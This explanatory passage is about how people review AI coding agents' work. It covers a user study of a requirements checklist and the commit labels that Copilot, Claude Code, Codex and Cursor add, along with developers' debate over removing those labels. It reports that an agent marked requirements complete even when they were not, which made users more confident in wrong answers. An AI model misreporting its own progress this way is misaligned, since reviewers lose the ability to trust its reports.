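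In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. With the new display, they took 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, down from 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6.

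Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed to this. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported it as complete, even if the report was wrong.

### Labels on AI-written code

Other programmers on a project see a commit, which is a saved set of changes with an author's name and a short message, but not the prompts or the plan. A label on the commit can show that an agent wrote the code.

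Copilot's cloud agent lists itself as the author of each commit and the person who gave it the task as co-author. Each commit also links to the agent's session log, so a reviewer can see why Copilot made a change, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Claude Code names its model as a co-author by default, but a single setting removes the label, as the developer's website VelvetShark shows. A setting also controls Codex's label, and Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) explains how a team can keep it for automated work and leave it blank for experiments. Other tools, such as Cursor, add no label unless somebody sets one up, according to the software consultancy SSW.

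Developers disagree about whether to keep these labels. VelvetShark gives reasons for removing them, including being the sole author, meeting an employer's rules on contributions, and keeping AI off one's GitHub profile. Christian Tietze takes the opposite view in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) and gives settings that make Claude Code the author instead of a co-author, so anyone reading the project's history can see which commits it wrote.

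The person who submits the code decides whether to label it, and may lose credit or face more suspicion for doing so. Labels mostly help reviewers and whoever has to repair the code later. So, as with optional lamps on driverless cars, people can infer little from a missing label, since a person could have written the code, the tool could add no label, or somebody could have removed it.

Reviewers often rely on the person who submits code to understand it as well as answer for it, so accepting responsibility for the code, whatever tool was used, may not be enough. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues knew what the code should produce but not all of how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. A reviewer who knew that would ask different questions.

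SSW advises developers to add their own names as co-authors to show that they have reviewed the agent's work. This makes clear who is responsible, but a developer who reviews the work in good faith can still miss a hidden error. As agents write more of the code, reviewers will also learn less from a label that appears on nearly every commit. A note of what the developer tested, such as whether a refund reduces the bill, would help them decide what to check next.
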